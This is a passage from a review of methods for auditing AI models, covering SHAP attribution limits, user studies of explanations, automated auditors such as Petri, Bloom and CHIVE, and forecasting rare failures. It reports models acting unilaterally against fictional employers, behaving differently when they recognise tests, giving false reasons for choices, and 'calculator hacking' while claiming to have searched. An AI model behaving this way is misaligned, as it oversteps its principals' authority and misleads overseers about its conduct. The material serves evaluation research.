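Scientists and companies often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over many inputs and drop the feature if the average is close to zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a model's output can depend on a feature even when this average is exactly zero. In the paper's example, the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. The output depends on both coordinates, but the SHAP value of the first coordinate is zero at every point of the ring.

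This is possible because SHAP mixes features from different inputs. To explain the model's output for one applicant, it may combine her income with another applicant's debts, creating an applicant unlike any in the data. The model's behaviour on such invented inputs can cancel out, in the SHAP score, its dependence on the feature for real inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that earlier researchers used the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

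Their remedy is to include the invented inputs in the average. Before computing SHAP, the analyst shuffles each column of the data table separately, so that incomes, debts and neighbourhoods are randomly combined. If a feature's SHAP values are zero for all possible combinations, the model does not depend on that feature for any of them. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1 and d features, an average score of at most ε guarantees that some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar guarantee, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP values.

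The guarantee is useful only when the scores are very small. With ten features and an average score of 0.001, the bound on the mean squared error is 0.1, which allows a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To limit the typical error to 0.1, the average score must fall to 0.0001. The bound also applies to the shuffled data as a whole, and real applicants may be a small part of it.

If the prompts follow a fixed form, as in the mortgage studies, an auditor could use this method on a language model by shuffling each field's values across prompts. Free text has no such fields, and swapping, say, the fifth words of unrelated prompts would mostly produce nonsense.

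Even a correct average describes only one trained model. Caraker and colleagues prove that when two features are strongly correlated and equally useful, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. Their example is a credit model in which income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information. Retraining the model with a different random seed could change which feature ranks first about half of the time, which would also change the main reason a lender reports for a denial. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. An auditor who wants to know what one deployed model does should not average across models, because that would hide how the deployed model differs from the others, but she should repeat the analysis whenever the developer retrains it.

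## User studies of local explanations

The theorems do not show how well people can use explanations of ordinary trained models. A reader can combine a highlighted word with general knowledge, or can misread it. Researchers have tested this in experiments where people see explanations and then try to predict a model's outputs, change them, or notice problems with the model.

### Predicting a model's outputs

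*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Each student studied 16 examples of a model's predictions, then predicted its outputs on new inputs without looking back at the examples. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions. In another version of the test, students saw an input, the model's output and an edited copy of the input. They predicted the model's output on the copy before and after reading an explanation of its output on the original.

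The explained examples had to differ from the test inputs because many explanations reveal the model's output. In the first version, the model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so a student who ignored the model and gave the true answer would score only 50%. The study lacked a control group that saw the 16 examples twice without explanations. A second look could therefore account for part of any gain, which makes the failures to find a gain more convincing.

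The study tested five explanation methods on two datasets, film reviews and income records, and collected 2,166 predictions from users. LIME raised users' accuracy on income records by 11.3 percentage points, from about 71%, but on film reviews by only 1.0 point. A method that compares an input with a similar known case raised accuracy on edited copies of inputs by 9.5 points, from 63%. No other gain was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in the 20 comparisons. But the margins of error were around ten points, so a moderately useful method could have failed to show a significant gain.

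LIME probably did better on income records because every record has the same few features, so what a student learns from one record applies to the next, while words differ from review to review. In one case the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor's only condition was the word "bittersweet". The edited copy had "teary" instead, so the anchor no longer applied and gave the students no information about how the model would rate it.

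Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions.

### Changing a model's outputs

Predicting a model's output requires weighing everything in the text, but a person may be able to change the output by knowing just a few words that matter. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore asked 173 crowd workers in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* to edit hotel reviews until a fake-review detector classified them differently, without changing the opinion of the hotel. The workers practised on 20 reviews, with highlights that updated as they typed. After every two practice reviews, they got a test review without highlights.

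Most groups worked with a detector built from BERT, an early language model. Some saw local explanations from LIME or integrated gradients. For a global explanation, the researchers had BERT label about 13,700 more reviews, then trained a linear model to predict those labels. The linear model gives each word one fixed weight, and it agreed with BERT 88% of the time. One group saw highlights based on these weights, and another saw the highlights and the 20 words with the largest weights for each label.

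| Shown during practice | Outputs predicted correctly | Verdicts changed in practice | Verdicts changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Imitator's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Imitator's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Integrated gradients helped only while the highlights were on the screen, and LIME did not help. The workers did pay attention to the highlights, making a third to a half of their edits on the top fifth of highlighted words. Without the lists, the imitator's weights fell just short of producing a significant gain in the test, so the lists probably accounted for much of the gain when both were shown.

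The successful explanation was global and needed only BERT's classifications, which an auditor with black-box access could collect. But fake reviews are an easy case for word lists, because a linear detector trained on the true labels was almost as accurate as BERT (87.8% compared with 89.8%). A linear model would probably approximate a chatbot much less accurately.

None of the explanations significantly improved workers' predictions of the model's outputs, not even the exact weights of the linear detector, which Arora and colleagues showed to a separate group. Those workers correctly predicted 54.5% of the detector's outputs, compared with 53.1% without the weights. Because the weights are faithful by construction, a poor result in a user study does not prove that an explanation is wrong about the model.

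### Finding an unknown fault

An auditor often doesn't know what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on spurious cues. These are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues.

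Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: gradient highlights, the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Without a warning, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the model, giving it a median rating of 2.

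Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the cue is unknown, which is a little harsh on two of them. Participants who were not warned about the cue and saw gradient highlights or TCAV gave the sound model a 4 and the faulty one a 3, whereas those with no explanation gave both a 4. The two methods therefore created some doubt, though too little for participants to reject the faulty model. Participants shown influential training images gave both models a 3, so those images did not help them tell the two apart.

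In separate measurements on X-rays and dog photos, gradient highlights also marked the tag for models that did not rely on it, which could wrongly confirm an auditor's suspicion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different methods do this. Such a score can show that the explanations contain the information, but people still have to notice it. All of Adebayo's evidence comes from images, and spurious cues in text may be easier or harder to see.

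### People predicting a large language model

Newer studies mostly test explanations that a language model writes itself. These are still local, but much easier to read than highlighted words. The benefit to people has remained small. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. With GPT-4's explanation of that answer, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

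The volunteers' notes suggest that they did best when GPT-4's explanation gave a criterion that also applied to the new question, and sometimes did worse when it contained a striking but irrelevant detail. For example, one volunteer took a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs as a sign of how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

### Language models as readers

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often test explanations on another model instead of on people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains a second model to imitate the model being explained, with and without explanations, and uses the gain in accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations are to people.

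Substituting language models for people in these studies is risky. In the study with the 28 volunteers, explanations improved the predictions of a weaker language model by about 30 points on average and those of a stronger one by about 15, compared with two points for people. The models, unlike the people, could decline to guess, so the figures are not fully comparable. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses.

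A language model used as a reader may also be able to predict a classifier's labels without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that text classifiers would choose. As in Hase and Bansal's test, the classifiers were wrong on half of the texts, so a reader that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, the readers scored above 70% when given only the task and the category names, with no information about the classifier. To score 70%, a reader must correctly predict at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

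On some tasks, explanations added little, whether they were word scores, written reasons or concepts. For a classifier of professions, one method described "dentist" by terms such as "teeth" and another by terms such as "Professor", and readers scored 71.2% with either. Gains were clearer when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, so some of the disappointing results may come from tasks that were too easy.

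An explanation can help users without being faithful to the classifier, even when the category names are hidden. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", the best explanation only revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon" and contained nothing about how the classifier works. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point that usefulness, which is all that user studies measure, does not prove faithfulness.

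Readable wording does not seem to make an explanation more useful either. In Hong and Roth's comparison of formats, naming the most important sentence improved a model's predictions by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence as one fluent sentence, the gain shrank to about two points. The plain version quoted the evidence in full, and the rewriting probably lost some of it.

### Trust without accuracy

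In other studies, people decide whether a model's answer is right, a task closer to finding its errors. In a preregistered experiment, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people judge from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations made people follow the prediction significantly more often, but no style measurably changed their accuracy. The increase in reliance was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Extreme persuasion did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people distrusted the tone.

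Simple arithmetic explains how trust can rise without accuracy. Suppose a model is right in a share p of cases, and people accept a share a of its right answers and b of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose an explanation raises the rate at which people accept a model's answers by d, both when the model is right and when it is wrong. If the model is right with probability p, people's accuracy changes by (2p − 1)d. For a model that is right half the time, the change is zero. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a 10-point rise in acceptance increases accuracy by 8 points, although people now miss more of the model's errors. An explanation that only persuades people to accept answers can therefore look useful in a study of an accurate model.

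*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) avoided this by making half the answers wrong. High-school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the graduates could not solve the problems themselves. Each group had 25 people, who judged eight problems each.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly |
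|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their data support this only weakly. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People seemed to catch errors best when they saw arguments both for and against the answer, but with about 200 judgements per group, differences of less than ten points could easily be due to chance.

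The participants' ratings fit the conclusion better. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The one-sided argument most often seemed to help them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. A fluent model can argue for a wrong answer as well as for a right one, and readers who cannot check the argument can judge it by little except how convincing it sounds.

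Better presentation of a model's reasoning may not help people judge its answers much. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided a model's solutions to maths problems into self-contained, cross-referenced steps. The 37 people who used this version rated it more useful and easier to use than the 43 people who read ordinary reasoning rated theirs. They judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% in the other group, but the difference was not significant. The restructured reasoning was also about three times as long.

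Explanations can help much more than this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 72.5% of questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, correctly with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with its predictions alone. The model scored 60%, so people with explanations beat it, although they still corrected fewer than half of its errors. Explanations probably helped more here because an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check an argument, whereas a student's profile doesn't determine whether the student will pass.

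Checking an argument this way can show that the answer is right, but not that the model used that argument to reach it. To find out whether it did, an auditor has to change the prompt and run the model again.

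## Prompt-editing experiments and behavioural tests

Changing a prompt and running the model again requires only black-box access, so an outside auditor can do it with any chatbot they can query. Behavioural tests differ mainly in who writes the prompts and whether the prompts stay fixed or change in response to the model's replies.

### Fixed suites and paired prompts

CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, brought fixed test suites from software testing to language-processing programs. Testers listed the abilities a program should have, such as handling negation, and wrote simple inputs with known answers to test each one. They also wrote invariance tests, which change something that should not matter, such as a person's name, and fail if the output changes. Directional tests change something that should push the output one way. For example, adding a complaint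 to a review should not make a program rate it as more positive.

A fixed suite tests every model on the same prompts and gives a failure rate for each ability. But once the prompts are public, they can end up in training data, and a new model may then pass because it was trained on them.

Paired-prompt evaluations run many invariance tests like the one using mortgage applications that differed only in the neighbourhood. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, uses them to look for political bias. Each pair contains requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, and a model scores badly if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence. Anthropic reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It has published the method and data, so outsiders can repeat the test. But comparing two essays takes more judgement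 than comparing two loan decisions, so the score depends on the grader as well as the model.

### Automated auditors

Writing realistic scenarios by hand is slow, particularly for long conversations in which the model uses tools. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program that uses language models to do most of this work. The researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario. An auditor model acts out the scenario with the target model, and a judge model scores the transcript.

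Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* works through a seed in which the auditor poses as a user at the start of a manic episode. The auditor writes a system prompt (the target's standing instructions) and a first message, in which the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada. After each reply, the auditor writes the next message and makes up results for any tools the target calls. If the target urges caution, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a milder version, perhaps a spontaneous road trip with no mention of savings. The target has no record of the abandoned branch. The judge then scores the target from 1 to 10 on traits such as sycophancy (undue agreement or flattery). It also scores the audit itself, for example on how realistic the scenario was.

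Rolling back a conversation is a good way to test whether a model can be persuaded to do something, but it doesn't reliably measure how often this happens with real users. They can't, or at least rarely do, delete a refusal from the conversation and try again with better wording.

Researchers can also use Petri to vary one factor at a time. In a pilot with 111 seeds and 14 models, some models tried to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies they worked for. Anthropic then removed parts of the scenario in turn. The models reported less when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act and when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. Without that freedom, GPT-5's average whistleblowing score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models reported the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets, so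 they may have been following a familiar plot more than weighing the harm.

The scores are most useful for comparing models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds and ran each with two auditor models and three judges, giving 1,086 scores per target. It warns that the absolute values depend on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could plausibly elicit a behaviour. Doubling the number of seeds about blackmail would raise every model's average blackmail score even if no model changed.

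Bloom, a companion program, measures one behaviour in depth (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). It works in four stages: a model analyses a description of the behaviour, a model writes scenarios that might elicit it, a model plays them out with the target, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

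The judge seems reasonably reliable. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, although Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying that model's mistakes. A bigger problem is that the elicitation rate depends on which models write and run the scenarios. Most auditors found a gap of about six points between a model instructed to become ever more peppy and the ordinary model, but GPT-5 found a gap of about one point. An elicitation rate therefore means little without the full configuration, which Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting.

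Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a version of Bloom that generates seeds and scoring rules and passes them to Petri. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* describes an add-on called Dish, which runs the target inside real agent software with that software's own system prompt and tools, so the auditor no longer has to invent them. The added realism matters because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

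| Test | What the auditor needs besides access to the model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Prompts with expected answers | Failure rate on those prompts |
| Paired prompts | Pairs that differ in one feature | Effect of that feature on the replies |
| Petri | Scenario descriptions, an auditor model and a judge model | Which behaviours can occur, and how models compare on the same scenarios |
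| Bloom | A description of one behaviour, and models to write, run and judge scenarios | Share of the generated scenarios in which the behaviour occurs |

### CHIVE: explaining odd replies to ordinary prompts

All of these tests start from a behaviour that somebody thought of. CHIVE, the system that traced a coding error to misleading parameter names, starts from ordinary prompts and looks for odd replies. Karvonen and colleagues took most of their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and proceeded in four steps:

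1. They collected 30 replies to each prompt from the model under study.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 read the replies and flagged unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of them. For each behaviour, it wrote a yes-or-no question that a grader could answer from a single reply.
3. An agent using the same model ran 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edited the prompt, collected 30 new replies and measured how often the behaviour now occurred.
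4. A judge model scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation.

An investigation costs one to two dollars in fees for the investigating models. This excludes the cost of running the model under study, which Karvonen and colleagues ran on their own servers. An auditor of a commercial chatbot would need 480 replies per investigation to test the original prompt and 15 edited versions.

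The coding error shows what such an investigation produces. A user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma usually put the range at 2 to 9. The agent tried these edits, among others:

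| Edit | Share of replies with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename both parameters to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

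Most of the error occurs only when both original names are present. Changing either name therefore removes most of it, whereas in the alarm example with two triggers, removing one word changed nothing. Adding up the effects of single edits is again misleading. Renaming "max" lowers the error rate by 70 points and renaming "min" lowers it by 80, but renaming both lowers it by only 83.

The agent's written explanation is less reliable than its measurements. The agent rejected the hypothesis that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and they base their evaluation only on the measured effects.

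The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a certain edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. This gap is sensible because the samples were small. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 replies has a standard error of about 13 points. A measured change of 50 points is almost certainly real, but a true change of 30 could be measured as 10, so "false" means that the edit probably had no large effect.

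CHIVE also found models giving wrong reasons for their choices. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. In the original prompt, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But Qwen picked the show in 30 of 30 replies when it was at the top of the list and in only 4 of 30 when it was at the bottom.

### Predicting the effects of edits from a model's activations

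The claims also gave Karvonen and colleagues a way to test tools that read a model's internal states. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five queries to one of three tools:

- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, each with a short label.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in a few sentences.
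- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

All three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. The table gives the results for three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

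| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target model, with different numbers of queries, and without the filters that had removed vague or badly designed claims. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to optimise the instructions for each tool, but it did not succeed.

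Their main explanation is that the tools describe what is present but not what causes what. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but the conversation already showed both. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims. Its outputs also contained weaker hints of a causal link, but these added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation.

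The explanation tools sometimes misled the predictor. In one conversation, Gemma called a tool for the streaming site Twitch with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned and which Gemma had copied from the default value of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Overall, the autoencoder made the predictor more likely to predict "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

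In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the team's summary of the study, Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, describes it as a fair test that counts against the tools, but not a test of the strongest case for them. Every claim in the study concerns something an auditor can edit in the prompt, which favours behavioural methods. The tools may be more valuable where no clean edit exists, for example if a model held back from causing harm only because it had concluded, without saying so, that it was being tested. This caveat is reasonable, but it also means the tools would be most useful where their outputs are hardest to check.

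The study did not test gradient attribution or influence functions. The three tools it tested all read activations, and none computes how the output depends on the prompt. Gradient attribution does, at least for very small changes, and it might have pointed to "max" and "min". Karvonen and colleagues suggest that causal claims may require access to the weights or to a model's internal circuits. They could have added gradients to that list, and computing attribution scores for the same claims would be a useful experiment.

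### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a certain edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to give the answer that matched the experiment's result. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

Both models got much better at predicting the effects of edits they had not seen in training, including edits to conversations from Petri. They also got better at predicting whether removing a hint from the prompt, such as the user's own opinion, would change the answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted a change. After training, on questions about who was at fault in a personal dispute, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 9% of those where it had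 not. The larger model still predicted a change too rarely, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the hint had mattered.

The training evidently taught the models general patterns in how a model responds to edits, which another model can learn equally well. The results therefore do not show that the models can introspect. On new conversations, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the text. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own.

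Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models less accurate. They proposed specific edits with confidence and were often wrong. A trained model could still suggest which edits to try first, but an auditor would have to test them. The theorem on feature attribution also supports this kind of direct testing.

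### Confounded edits and hidden mechanisms

An edit is confounded if it changes more than the feature under study. Swapping a first name can change not only the ethnicity that a model infers but also the age or social class. Moving a mortgage applicant to a different neighbourhood changes everything the model associates with the place, perhaps including house prices. A change in the decision still shows that the edit mattered, but not which of these associations was responsible.

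Confounds are common even in careful work. In CHIVE, a judge model flagged about 10% of the edits because they changed several things at once, sometimes by accident in a long prompt. About 10% of the effects also disappeared when an agent made the same edit in different words. An auditor can guard against both problems by making the same change in several ways, and by changing the suspected confound alone. In the randomNum edits, for example, showing the function by itself ruled out the surrounding script as the cause, and using the names "upper" and "lower" showed that the effect was not limited to two particular words.

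The same problem affects whole test suites. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some models had missed the opportunities for misconduct, which the revised scenarios introduced later and surrounded with routine material, so the drop may not reflect better behaviour.

Even a clean edit does not reveal the mechanism inside the model, because two networks can compute the alarm's rule in different ways and still give the same output for every input. The names "upper" and "lower" caused Gemma's coding error in 57% of replies, which makes it less likely that Gemma had only memorised a familiar function with parameters called "max" and "min". The meaning of the names seems to matter, but the edits do not show where in the network it overrides the arithmetic, or whether the same process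 causes other errors.

For many audits, it is enough to know that editing the prompt changes the output. A regulator who finds that changing the neighbourhood in a loan application changes the model's decision does not need to know which layer is responsible. The mechanism matters more when the auditor has to predict the model's behaviour on untested prompts.

CHIVE's explanations are also local, since each investigation concerns one prompt, though some extend a little beyond it. In one case, a model replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB. The agent tried other prompts and found the same behaviour with MATLAB, but never with R or JavaScript.

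Explanations also depend on someone thinking of the right edit, though this may be easier than it seems. Karvonen and colleagues described four puzzling behaviours to older Claude models, leaving out the causes that the natural-language autoencoder had helped find. For each behaviour, the models' first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts. Thinking of a behaviour to look for is probably harder than guessing its cause.

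### Zero failures in 3,000 trials

An auditor who tests a model 3,000 times without a failure has not shown that it never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

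If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.001. A model with that failure rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million similar uses. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure. CHIVE collects 30 replies per prompt, which gives a limit of about 10%. This is one reason it investigates only frequent behaviours.

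The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Suppose an auditor collects three replies to each of 1,000 prompts. If the model always fails on a few unusual prompts, the repeated replies add no information. The sample is then effectively 1,000, and the limit rises to about 3 in 1,000. If the prompts are unlike those of real users, the limit applies only to prompts like the auditor's.

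### Forecasting rare failures

Several recent methods are meant to estimate rates too low for plain sampling. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling becomes impractical at rates of about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a prompt that got a safe reply once may get a harmful one on another try. They call the chance of a harmful reply the prompt's elicitation probability. In a large set of prompts, most of the risk usually comes from the few with the highest probabilities. They find that −log Q(n) tends to shrink as a power of n, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They fit this relationship to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extrapolate it to larger numbers of prompts.

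Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no failures, even though some user is forecast to find a prompt that elicits the behaviour about one time in ten.

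Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to tell whether a danger is remote or likely, but not to estimate a rate precisely. The method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. Most of the experiments also relied on the model's token probabilities, which black-box auditors lack.

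Importance sampling estimates the chance of a harmful reply to a particular prompt. The auditor collects replies from a less safe model that often produces harmful ones, and weights each reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the less safe one. If half of 500 replies are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the real model, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimates of about this size from 500 samples, whereas sampling the real model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful reply. This method also needs probabilities from the model, to calculate the weights.

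*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model does something rare, using only its replies. The method breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. To estimate how often a model produces extremely long replies, the researchers run a batch of prompts, keep those with the longest replies, generate variations on them, and repeat until enough replies pass the target length. If each of three rounds keeps the top 10%, and 40% of the last batch passes the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 in 10,000. The method worked on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries. But it builds its prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens rather than using text written by users. Eshra and colleagues accept that the results are suitable for comparing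 models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes that developers fine-tune a model so that its worst-case risk is easier to forecast from a small test.

The best evidence on real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new replies, then compared these rates with the real ones after the new model's release. Over three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

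Even a crude forecast can get a high correlation here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between their test environment and the real product.

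An outside auditor has no access to OpenAI's logs but can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and in 64% of cases they correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more. The method is imprecise, but it needs only queries and a grader, and it gives better evidence about ordinary use than scenarios designed to provoke misconduct.

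Replaying real conversations also relies less on the tester's imagination. Hardly anyone would have written a test for calculator hacking, but Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

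Researchers can count the faults that an audit missed only in models where they planted the faults themselves, because no one has a complete list of what a commercial model might do wrong.

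## Comparisons on models with planted behaviour

Researchers plant a behaviour by training an existing model further on examples of a rule or habit they have chosen, such as recommending only used cars. They then know what an audit should find and can score every tool against it. Papers in this field usually call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice in biology.

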